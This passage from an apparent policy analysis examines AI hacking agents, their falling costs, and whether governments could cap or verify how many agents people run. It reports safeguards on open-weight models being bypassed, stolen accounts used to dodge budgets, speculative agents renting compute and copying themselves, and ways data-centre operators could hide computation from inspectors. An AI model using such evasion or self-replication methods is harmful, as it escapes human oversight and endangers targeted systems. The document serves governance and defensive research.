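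The lag is an average over many tasks, and it was much wider for some kinds of attack. In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest models gained full control of the program, enough to run any code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. At that point, someone who wanted a Chrome exploit could not have relied on buying more Kimi K3 runs to get one.

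GLM-5.3 came out the following month. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and built an attack on it. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. This worked against six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 of compute each.

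On those figures, $5,000 would buy about five such exploits. $1 million would not buy a thousand, because Mozilla publishes a limited number of suitable fixes and each is useful only until the update reaches users. But a single page carrying an exploit works on anyone who visits it with a vulnerable browser, so a lone criminal can afford the compute for an attack that threatens many people without running many agents. The Firefox and Chrome tests aren't directly comparable, because published fixes give a model a strong hint, but a serious browser exploit is now clearly affordable on a small budget.

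Open-weight models are also much easier to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has argued for keeping such models restricted, so they have an interest in the comparison. But the joint government test of Kimi K3 also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who has a model's files can retrain it to stop refusing, so stronger safeguards at release would only help for a while.

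Hardware is a weaker barrier than it looks. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. That finding was about general ability, and hacking ability may take longer to reach home computers. If it follows the same pattern, criminals will be able to run models about as good at hacking as today's best on their own computers by the end of 2027, and no provider will be able to see what they are doing. One graphics card could run only a few agents at a time, but a patient attacker could leave them running for months.

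### Stolen and resold access

Attackers can also use closed models through other people's accounts. The NCSC's November assessment found that the attackers that autumn had used illegally resold access, among other tools. When a thief uses a company's account, the company gets the bill, so the thief's own budget no longer limits the number of agents. In a hypothetical case where a thief could spend $50,000 through a stolen account before anyone noticed, that would pay for nearly 590 runs on Opus, ten times as many as a lone criminal's $5,000.

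Such access tends not to last, because the account's owner may notice the bill, and the provider can see an unusual jump in use and cut the account off. Stolen access is therefore better suited to a short surge than to a campaign lasting months, though people who buy it from resellers can partly get around this by paying for another account when they lose one. The safeguards also still apply, so a model used through an ordinary stolen account may refuse to hack. Stealing the model's files avoids the provider altogether, but leading companies guard those files much more closely than customers guard their passwords, and the thief then needs enough chips to run the model.

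An agent might eventually obtain computing power for itself. Researchers who have studied agents that could run whole campaigns without people expect this to be among the hardest parts of operating independently. An initial set-up might need tens to hundreds of high-end chips. The researchers think an agent could try to buy, rent or steal the capacity, and that cloud services would be easier to use than physical chips, which people must install and maintain. In one set of tests, agents could navigate providers' websites but struggled with identity checks.

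Once it had the capacity, such an agent could start more copies of itself, which would help most with work that divides easily, such as surveying many possible targets. This growth could sustain itself only if the copies brought in more money or computing power than they used, and kept doing so as defenders shut them down. This scenario is much more speculative than one in which a person uses a stolen account.

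### Do high costs favour rich attackers?

Withers argued in 2025 that the cost of running the best models would help well-resourced attackers. Most automated security tools used to need very little computing power, so defenders could run them on every system. The most powerful AI models need a lot, and even more when they work on a problem for longer, so defenders may not be able to afford to run them everywhere. The same imbalance already exists with human experts, because a company can't assign one to every machine.

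The best evidence against this argument is how fast prices are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. On a multiple-choice science exam, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

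If prices fell 13-fold a year, a $1 million campaign would cost $5,000 after about two years, bringing a criminal group's operation within a lone criminal's budget. It could take longer, because prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 4.7-fold, the same drop would take nearly three and a half years. Estimates also vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study, cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics competition to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

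None of those tests was about hacking, but AISI's prices allow a rough check. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and cost 40% as much on the tasks that both always solved. If that rate continued for a year, the cost would fall about 15-fold. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, from five months earlier, at a forty-fifth of the cost, a much faster fall. Both comparisons are between different companies' models, so part of the saving may come from how the companies set prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on the longer range, so prices may be falling more slowly for whole intrusions than for short tasks.

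The two arguments are about different costs. The price of a given level of skill keeps falling, but an attacker who always wants the best model has to pay the latest price and may also choose to run it for longer. CyberScoop reports that the best models can have far higher token costs, and doubts that many people or organisations have the budget for large searches with them. But the cost looks lower in its own example. When Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects for flaws, agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, and a coordinated group found 266 with 27 million. At the Opus range price, 27 million tokens would cost about $23, or about $230 at ten times that price. The search would cost more if the totals leave out most of the text that the agents read.

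Falling prices make it more realistic for defenders to check every system with last year's model. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and each takes an $85 run to check. Checking them all costs $85,000, while an attacker who has picked out ten pays $850. If prices fall 13-fold, the company pays about $6,500 and the attacker about $65. The attacker still pays a hundredth as much, but many more companies can afford $6,500 than $85,000. Withers's concern then applies mainly to flaws that only this year's model can find, and the Windows bug search suggests there are many of these.

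Rich attackers therefore keep an advantage against well-defended targets. Falling prices help poor attackers more, and the organisations most exposed are those that change slowly. If prices keep falling at the average rate, a hospital still running the same software in two years will face roughly 170 times as many attempts for the same attacker spending, provided attackers still find it worth attacking.

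## What could a limit on deployment scale count?

If $5,000 can keep dozens of cheap agents running for a month, a government might want to limit how many agents people run. It would first have to decide what to count. Existing AI rules offer little guidance, because most of them select models by how much computation was used to train them, regardless of how much is used to run them.

### What training thresholds leave out

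A training-compute threshold places extra duties on a developer once a model's training has used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup>. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK thresholds and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

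Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that this leaves a way round the thresholds. His example in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's figure. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model that took 10<sup>27</sup>. An earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that produces roughly this result:

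$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

Here *C* is training compute and *k* is the multiple of normal inference compute. When *k* is 10,000, the second term is 2.8, so the model performs as if it had been trained with 10<sup>26.8</sup> FLOP.

Ord attached several conditions. The argument applies only to compute used after a model's release, since any inference a company runs during development counts towards the training total. Extra inference also helps most on long tasks whose answers a computer can check, which include a lot of hacking. And many techniques stop improving at some point however much compute is added, although companies were finding ways to raise that limit. Ord therefore didn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. Models above them also gain from inference, and the most capable models will probably still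 need a lot of training. In February 2025 he wrote of "breaking" the threshold strategy, but by October he wrote only of complicating it.

There is some evidence that much of the progress at the time came from more inference compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points. He attributed 28 of those points to longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens, and six to better answers at the same length. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a limit on tokens per task would have removed most of that improvement.

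Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on a larger set of public benchmark results. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score, almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. The worked example, on a graduate-level science test, gives a factor of about 14. But in every period, performance levelled off at some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Ord's exchange rate therefore seems about right, but current models probably can't make up a thousandfold difference in training with extra inference.

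The study mostly covers science and mathematics, relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and leaves out repeated attempts. It also came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds. Still, AISI saw the same pattern in hacking when GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a cyber range although it had tokens left.

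All of this is about *b*, the number of tokens an agent uses on one target. Ord discusses the number of copies mainly to say that it would fall. With a fixed stock of chips, using 100 times as much compute per task allows only a hundredth as many tasks at once. An operator whose total compute was limited could still choose between a few long attacks and many short ones.

### Three reforms from "The Inference Gap"

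Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, turns this argument into proposals for regulators. The paper identifies three gaps in current rules:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a model below a training threshold can match models above it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's figure, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.
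- **Evaluation staleness:** a test at one token budget doesn't describe a model that customers later run on a larger one.
- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors often can't see a model's written reasoning, and the reasoning they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Caparelli Piochi uses a hacking agent to show how the gaps combine. The agent's model is below the training threshold and scores below the danger level when testers give it a standard budget. But if the agent can access the web and run code, it can call the model hundreds of times as it searches for weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published flaws.

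The paper proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, that evaluators test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and that companies log the full reasoning in high-risk uses. None of these proposals needs a research breakthrough. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the largest models already requires developers to account for inference compute, so testing at the largest budget would partly make an existing duty more specific.

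AISI's results strongly support the second reform. The first would do little about breadth, because a maximum per call does not limit the number of calls. An operator with 1,000 agents could make hundreds of thousands of calls, all within the declared budget. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single agent's task can use far more compute than the model's training did, but none of the reforms would limit that total. For open-weight models, the proposal is only that developers publish the information with the model.

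In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, come closer to including the number of agents. They note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For a hacker with $5,000 and three weeks, the answer would be a number of breaches. But this is still a way to evaluate models and does not restrict what the hacker does.

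### Six possible units

A good unit for a limit would rise and fall with harm, produce counts that are hard to dispute, and keep the same meaning from year to year. The table gives six candidate units and a rough figure for each from the Cairn campaign, in which one operator's agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in three weeks.

| Unit | What it counts | Cairn campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous instances | Agents running at the same moment | 55 |
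| Tokens per customer per day | Text that a customer's agents read and write in a day | 9.5 billion |
| Chip-hours of inference | Time that chips spend running models | 4,600 |
| Spending | Money paid for inference | $5,000 |
| Users | People or organisations with access to the model | 1 |
| Outside systems contacted | Other people's sites or machines that the agents connect to | 1,200 |

The token and chip figures use the earlier assumptions of 2,000 tokens per second per agent and six agents per GPU, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

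**Simultaneous instances.** A limit could count how many agents run at once. This tracks harm fairly well when each target needs its own break-in, because harm then grows with the number of agents. But it is hard to define one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of how groups of agents might grow, counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. That works in theory because researchers can specify each system's tools and resources. A regulator would have to decide whether an agent that hands work to 20 helpers counts as one agent or 21. An operator could also keep the count low by having one agent switch between several targets while it waits for replies.

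A limit on instances also allows more break-in attempts as agents get faster. If a break-in takes 23 hours, 100 agents can make about 104 attempts a day, compared with more than 1,000 if it takes 2.3 hours.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each copy of an agent separately. Agents copy themselves too quickly for anyone to approve each copy, so the rules for copying would have to be set in advance. Banks and other companies would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. That might work for agents that need a bank's cooperation, but hacking agents can act without their victims' cooperation. The proposal also couldn't stop people from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system.

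**Tokens per customer per day.** Providers already count tokens for billing, so the total is easy to establish. Who counts as one customer is harder to establish, since a hacker with ten accounts would have ten allowances. Token counts also track harm poorly, because most tokens have nothing to do with hacking. At 2,000 tokens per second, an agent uses about 173 million a day whether it is writing software or hacking. A software company with 55 coding agents running at that rate would have the same daily count as the Cairn campaign. A token from a strong model can also do more damage than one from a weak model, so a single cap for all models would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

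**Chip-hours of inference.** A limit on chip-hours would cover people who run open-weight models on rented machines, whom a limit on a model provider's customers would miss. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. But a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one, and the count has to separate inference from training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can currently distinguish the two by their patterns of computation, but the patterns may become more alike. The bigger problem is that hacking doesn't need many chips. Nine GPUs could supply 4,600 chip-hours in about three weeks, and a cap low enough to prevent that would affect many ordinary businesses.

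**Spending.** Spending is easy to audit and can be compared across models and providers. However, a hacker using a stolen account spends nothing, and one who already owns a computer pays only for electricity. Providers also charge different prices for the same model. A spending cap becomes outdated faster than caps on the other measures, as the next section shows.

**Users.** The number of users measures how widely a model has spread. This is relevant to harm because a larger group of users probably includes more hackers. If one user in 100,000 is a hacker (an invented figure), a model with 10 million users has 100 hackers. But the Cairn operator would count as one user, the same as a student getting help with an essay. Providers can count registered accounts, but nobody knows how many people use a downloaded model.

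The number of **outside systems contacted** comes closest to *n*, the number of targets. An attack on 1,200 sites counts as 1,200 however cheap or fast the agents are. But this is also the hardest quantity to count, partly because a company may own hundreds of servers or share one with hundreds of other companies. A harmless agent doing market research might also visit a thousand websites in a day. Counting only hostile contacts would avoid this, but someone would have to judge which ones are hostile, and unauthorised access is already a crime in most countries. Some attacks also need no outgoing contact. A web page with a Firefox exploit, like the ones GLM-5.3 wrote, attacks whoever visits it.

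None of the six units does well on all three tests. Tokens and spending are the easiest to count, but they are poor indicators of whether anyone is being attacked. The unit that best measures an attack's breadth is the hardest to count.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a rule caps each customer's spending on inference at $5,000 every three weeks, and an intrusion costs $50, as in the Cairn campaign. Each customer could then pay for 100 intrusions in that period. If the cost per intrusion falls 13-fold each year, the same $5,000 would pay for 1,300 after one year and 16,900 after two. To keep the number at 100, the government would have to lower the cap to about $385 after one year and $30 after two, which is less than many hobbyists spend.

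The 13-fold figure is not based on hacking, so the rate for hacking could be quite different. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another method that leaves out an outlier. Those rates would give 7,300 or 2,700 intrusions. Roodman and Bye found a slower rate of 4.7-fold for older levels of ability, which would give 470. Harm would probably grow more slowly than the number of intrusions as good targets ran out.

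How fast a cap loosens depends on its unit, because the cost of an intrusion has three parts:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens} \times \text{chip-hours per token} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

A token cap allows more intrusions only when agents need fewer tokens for each one. A chip-hour cap also allows more when chips process tokens faster, and a spending cap allows more in both cases and when chip time gets cheaper. The table uses an invented example in which the 13-fold fall in cost consists of a fourfold drop in tokens, a 2.5-fold drop in chip time per token and a 1.3-fold drop in the price of chip time. Each cap initially allows 100 intrusions.

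| Cap on | Intrusions allowed after one year |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 |
| Chip-hours | 1,000 |
| Spending | 1,300 |
| Simultaneous instances | Depends on how much faster the agents work |
| Users | No fixed number, because each user can do more |
| Outside systems contacted | 1,250 at most, however cheap the agents become |

The last row assumes a cap of 1,250 systems and a success rate of 8%, which gives 100 intrusions. A better model could raise the success rate, but not above 100%, so this cap would still limit intrusions to 1,250 after ten years, while the limit under every other cap in the table can keep rising.

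Governments could instead update a token cap every year. An institute such as AISI could measure how many tokens the best models need per successful attack, and governments could adjust the cap to match. This would work only if the tests kept up with new models, and customers would get a lower allowance each year even for work unrelated to hacking.

A cap can also be a ratio. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a January 2026 US rule that required exporters of certain AI chips to show that the processing power of the chips they exported would not exceed 50% of what they shipped to US customers. A ratio remains useful to a government that cares about its lead over a rival, even as chips improve. But it would not hold harm from hacking steady, because that harm depends on the absolute number of attacks.

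### Rules that already touch scale

The EU's AI Act already takes the number of users into account. The European Commission can decide that a model below the training threshold is equivalent to one above it, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex gives no figure. The Annex also lists a model's autonomy, its "scalability" and the tools it can use, but the only computation it lists is the amount used for training.

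These criteria help determine which developers have extra duties. They don't limit scale, because a developer with 10,000 business customers is free to sign up more. They also measure how widely a model has spread, not how heavily any one customer uses it, so a hacker with a thousand agents would add at most one to the count.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to a limit on scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described it as bringing remote access to computing power further into line with the controls on shipping chips. Before the rule, the government had treated the two differently. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside its export rules. Chinese companies could therefore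 use advanced American chips in other countries without importing them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw chip speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At six agents per GPU, those chips could run about 4,500 agents at once.

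The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid it just by dividing its chips among several buildings. Providers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule might combine them, and to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers. It also suggests that the industry comment on the threshold and on how sites are added together, both of which can be disputed even when a rule counts physical chips.

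The rule shows that a government can write a number for scale into law. But it is meant to restrict China's access to computing power in general, and it covers training as well as inference. A lone criminal needs far fewer than 760 chips. A state's campaign might need thousands, but the rule would affect it only if the state rented the chips from a data centre the rule covers.

AI companies commonly cap how many requests and tokens a customer can use per minute, mostly to share out their capacity, and raise the cap for customers who have paid reliably. These caps limit deployment scale, but for commercial reasons, and a hacker who pays on time may qualify for a higher one. For security work, some companies give vetted organisations access to models or functions that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's programme for defenders also gave them usage credits, so they could use its models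 at greater scale.

### The case for limiting models instead

Withholding a capability prevents anyone from using it at scale. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra completed it every time, so withholding Astra would probably do more to protect such a network than any cap on Sol's deployment.

Limits on models also affect fewer people than limits on use, because only a few companies can train the strongest models, while more than a billion people use AI. In his February 2025 essay, Ord observed that training thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that included inference would depend on what each customer does with a model, so it would be harder to write into a rule and to apply.

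Ruiloba Portilla's results strengthen the case that a limit on training also limits what people can achieve with inference. This holds if performance levels off as token budgets grow and models with more training do better at every budget. MIRI's proposal relies on this effect. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval above 10<sup>22</sup>, much lower than any threshold now in force.

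Goemans and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own position. Many of the most impressive AI systems for tasks such as finding software flaws used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model is still the best place to intervene. They reply that as cheap models improve, more people can do serious damage, even if the best models still enable the most. This reply applies better to attacks like the Cairn campaign than to attacks on well-defended networks, where cheap models still fail.

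Scale limits would also hurt defenders, who often need to search more widely than attackers do. Under a $5,000 cap, a company with 1,000 systems to check at $85 each could check only 58, while an attacker needs just one weak system among the other 942. A uniform cap would stop projects like Mozilla's search for Firefox bugs. Exempting defenders would help, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and small organisations without a security team might find it hardest to apply.

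Limits on models also hinder defenders. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, Mozilla can't use it to find flaws. Fixed training thresholds also become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer FLOP and stay below the threshold. Ord's February essay cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year, because of both better algorithms and better chips.

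Withholding a capability is effective only until a competitor releases something similar, which open-weight developers have recently done within months. Limits on future models also wouldn't remove the ones that people have already downloaded. Of the two approaches, only limits on scale could apply to those models, and they are hard to apply to people who run models on their own machines.

### Combining the two

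A government could set a lower allowance for more capable models. The harm formula suggests how. Suppose the aim is to keep each customer's expected number of successful attacks below *H*. An attacker with many similar targets will choose the attempt length that gives the most successes per token, so the allowance in tokens would be

$$A = \frac{H}{\max_b \; p(b)/b}$$

AISI's hypothetical model, described earlier, was most efficient in short attempts of 2 million tokens. These succeeded 5% of the time, or once per 40 million tokens on average. If *H* is one success a day, the allowance is 40 million tokens a day. A model that needs a tenth as many tokens per success would be allowed 4 million a day, and a model that never succeeds would need no limit.

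The 40-million-token limit in this example would also interrupt harmless work. At 2,000 tokens per second, a programmer's coding agent would reach it in less than six hours and have to stop before the end of the working day.

Safeguards could allow a larger allowance. If they reduce the success of hacking attempts by 99%, the same calculation gives 4 billion tokens a day, enough to run about 23 agents continuously. A version without safeguards would keep the lower allowance unless the customer could show a legitimate need. This calculation would be only as reliable as the estimate of how well the safeguards work, and an attacker who bypassed them would have 100 times the intended allowance.

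Allowances could also depend on the customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define what a developer must do as models become more capable, but include little about who should have access to them. It proposes tiers of access that reuse the companies' existing capability thresholds and evaluations. An anonymous customer might get a weak model with a large allowance or a strong model with a small one, while a hospital's security team could get a strong model with a large allowance. This would reduce the burden on defenders but give attackers more reason to steal their accounts.

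High use could also trigger an inspection instead of a refusal. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could inspect a customer's activity when their inference use jumps and an automatic filter also detects dangerous content, unless the activity fits the known work of a verified user. Suppose a provider has a million customers and each signal wrongly flags 1% of them. Either signal alone would flag about 10,000 innocent customers, but requiring both would flag only about 100 if the errors are independent. In practice, security companies would often trigger both signals, which is why verification matters. Goemans and colleagues doubt that hacking will always need enough compute to stand out from other work.

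Ord suggests keeping the main training threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup>, for models trained to make good use of large amounts of inference. This would cover models like DeepSeek-R1 without anyone having to measure how much inference customers use. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut than a single threshold. It would also do nothing about an operator who runs thousands of copies of a model trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

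An allowance that falls as capability rises works only while a company controls access to the model. A government that wanted a low allowance for the most capable models would therefore also have to stop developers from publicly releasing their weights, which is a limit on the models themselves.

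## Could such a limit be checked and enforced?

A government could probably enforce a limit on operations that need thousands of chips. It would struggle to enforce one on campaigns like Cairn, the $5,000 series of hacks against online shops, which needed less than a thousandth of a large data centre's capacity. For operations of any size, measuring how much computing someone used would not distinguish attackers from security testers, who can use just as much.

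### Four places to count

The company that serves a model can best see how people use it. It counts tokens for billing, knows which account used them, and can read an agent's instructions and commands. But it sees only its own service. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting hacking agents, mention a campaign against the Mexican government that used both Anthropic's Claude Code and an OpenAI model. Each company could have seen only its own part. Neither would see a campaign run on a downloaded open-weight model. Lawful customers lose the most privacy if the company reads their text, which may include unreleased software or a list of unfixed flaws. A token count reveals much less, though it still shows how heavily a business relies on AI.

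A cloud provider knows who is paying for its chips, how many they rent and for how long, even when the customer runs an open-weight model. It usually can't tell what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that checking a customer's work in detail is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". A record of chip use could also reveal the timing and size of a lawful customer's project, and it might reach a competitor, because some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models.

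A meter on a data centre's chips or power supply counts computation no matter who owns the model. This includes an AI company's own work, which a count of customers' use leaves out. However, the meter can't link computation to a customer or a target, and it doesn't cover a hacker's home computer. It reveals little about any one user because it adds everyone's work together, but it shows how busy the data centre is, which the owner may want to keep secret.

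A foreign inspector sees what the host country declares and allows. At a declared site, the inspector can compare the declaration with independent measurements, but inspectors have to find undeclared sites some other way. Few governments would let a foreign official read prompts from their military or intelligence services. Companies would worry about trade secrets reaching a foreign state, so researchers try to design checks that reveal as little as possible to the inspector.

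### A meter cannot see permission

Companies pay security testers to attack their systems. The testers use the same models and tools as criminals, and a thorough test can use as many tokens as a real attack. The test is lawful because the system's owner has given permission, which can't be determined from a token count.

When Snorre Fagerland searched the internet for open Cairn control panels, he found more than 20 that probably belonged to criminals and many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers. He could sort them because the panels showed the targets and the instructions. The most active criminal group had over 1,100 attack projects across 14 panels, but a testing company with 1,100 client websites could have produced similar numbers.

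An AI company could check permission directly by asking testers for evidence of the owners' consent, then comparing the systems it covers with the addresses their agents contact. The company would have to read the agents' commands, and someone would have to confirm that each consent was genuine. Some lawful testers would have no individual agreement to show, because many organisations invite anyone to look for flaws in their systems within published rules.

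Searching for flaws in downloaded software is even harder to judge, because the agents don't contact anyone. A criminal looking for Firefox bugs could run the same search as Mozilla, with the same prompts. They would differ only in what they did with the results, possibly weeks later and on another machine.

### Dividing the work or moving it

An operator can divide the work among several accounts or companies, or move it to private hardware. For example, an AI company might review every account that uses more than a billion tokens a day, enough to run about six agents continuously. The Cairn campaign's estimated 9.5 billion would trigger a review if one account used them all, but not if they were spread evenly over ten.

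Attacks on many separate targets are easy to divide among AI companies because the agents hardly need to communicate. To recognize the parts as one attack, the companies would have to share information about their customers, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts. In the tests described earlier, agents that tried to rent computing power for themselves struggled with such checks, so even simple ones have some value. The checks do much less against someone using a stolen or resold account, because the original owner has already passed them. They also identify only who is paying, which is weak evidence of what the agents will do.

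Ord expects these checks to work less well as inference becomes more important. Training a large model works best with many chips in one place, whereas inference can run at many sites and more companies can supply it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a system in which people sell inference from their own consumer graphics cards. Its spot checks verify that buyers get the work they paid for, so an honest seller could serve a hacker and still pass every check.

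### Checking what a data centre runs

Most research on verification assumes a more formal setting, in which a data centre's operator declares its work and an inspector who doesn't trust the operator checks the declaration. The inspector can't rely on the chips' own records, because the operator controls the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that trustworthy records would need tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software that don't yet exist.

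One possible way to check a limit is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about what the chip has run. Nvidia's H100 has one on the AI chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it the most relevant current product but concludes that it needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

An inspector could avoid trusting the chips by measuring their power from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. They start from

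$$P = rF + P_0$$

where *P* is the power drawn, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The inspector sees only *P*. The energy per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the chip's settings, both of which the operator controls. Many cheap operations can therefore draw the same power as a few expensive ones.

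On Nvidia's A100 chips, the researchers found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity while matching the energy use of honest work. Their upper limit, which makes every assumption in the operator's favour, was 116%. It exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. When the inspector could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted several other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. All these figures assume that the declared work took place, which needs a separate check.

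A second approach uses the pattern of the current instead of the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, in which a model was reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

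The detector depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed the best-disguised training run. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have seen no sign of a problem. The test used a model of 168 million parameters on one chip, whereas the largest models run across many chips.

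The detector could miss a hacking campaign in a data centre that has declared that it runs inference. It raises an alarm when a chip does something unlike its declared work, but a hacking agent reads prompts and writes answers, just as a coding agent does, so the current may well look normal. Kimpson tested for hidden training but did not test for hacking.

Other methods check that operators ran the inference they declared. *DiFR* (2025) gives a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and random seed, then compares its tokens with the operator's. The method allows for small differences, which are normal because chips round numbers differently. It still detects almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when an operator has substituted a more compressed version of the model. The code is public and works with vLLM, a common program for running models.

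*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes the rounding differences by using whole numbers, so honest machines produce identical results and any mismatch is suspicious. But the paper demonstrates only that honest machines agree, and doesn't provide a protocol for catching a dishonest one. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original work, so inspectors would have to check samples.

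*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop an operator from changing the records before an inspector picks a sample. A device on the data centre's outside connections would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The inspector would receive only the hashes and later choose some at random. The operator would then have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

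If a share *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, the same formula as for repeated break-in attempts. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records, however large the data centre is. Nobody has yet built and tested the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. A weakness in the design is that an operator might hide data in the wording of ordinary answers, which in the worst case would be fast enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days.

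More restrictive ideas exist only as proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making chips that run only models approved by an international authority. It also considers keeping an essential part of a model in a monitored data centre, so that nobody could run the model undetected. This second idea would work only if outsiders could not rebuild the missing part. Neither idea would affect models and chips that people already have.

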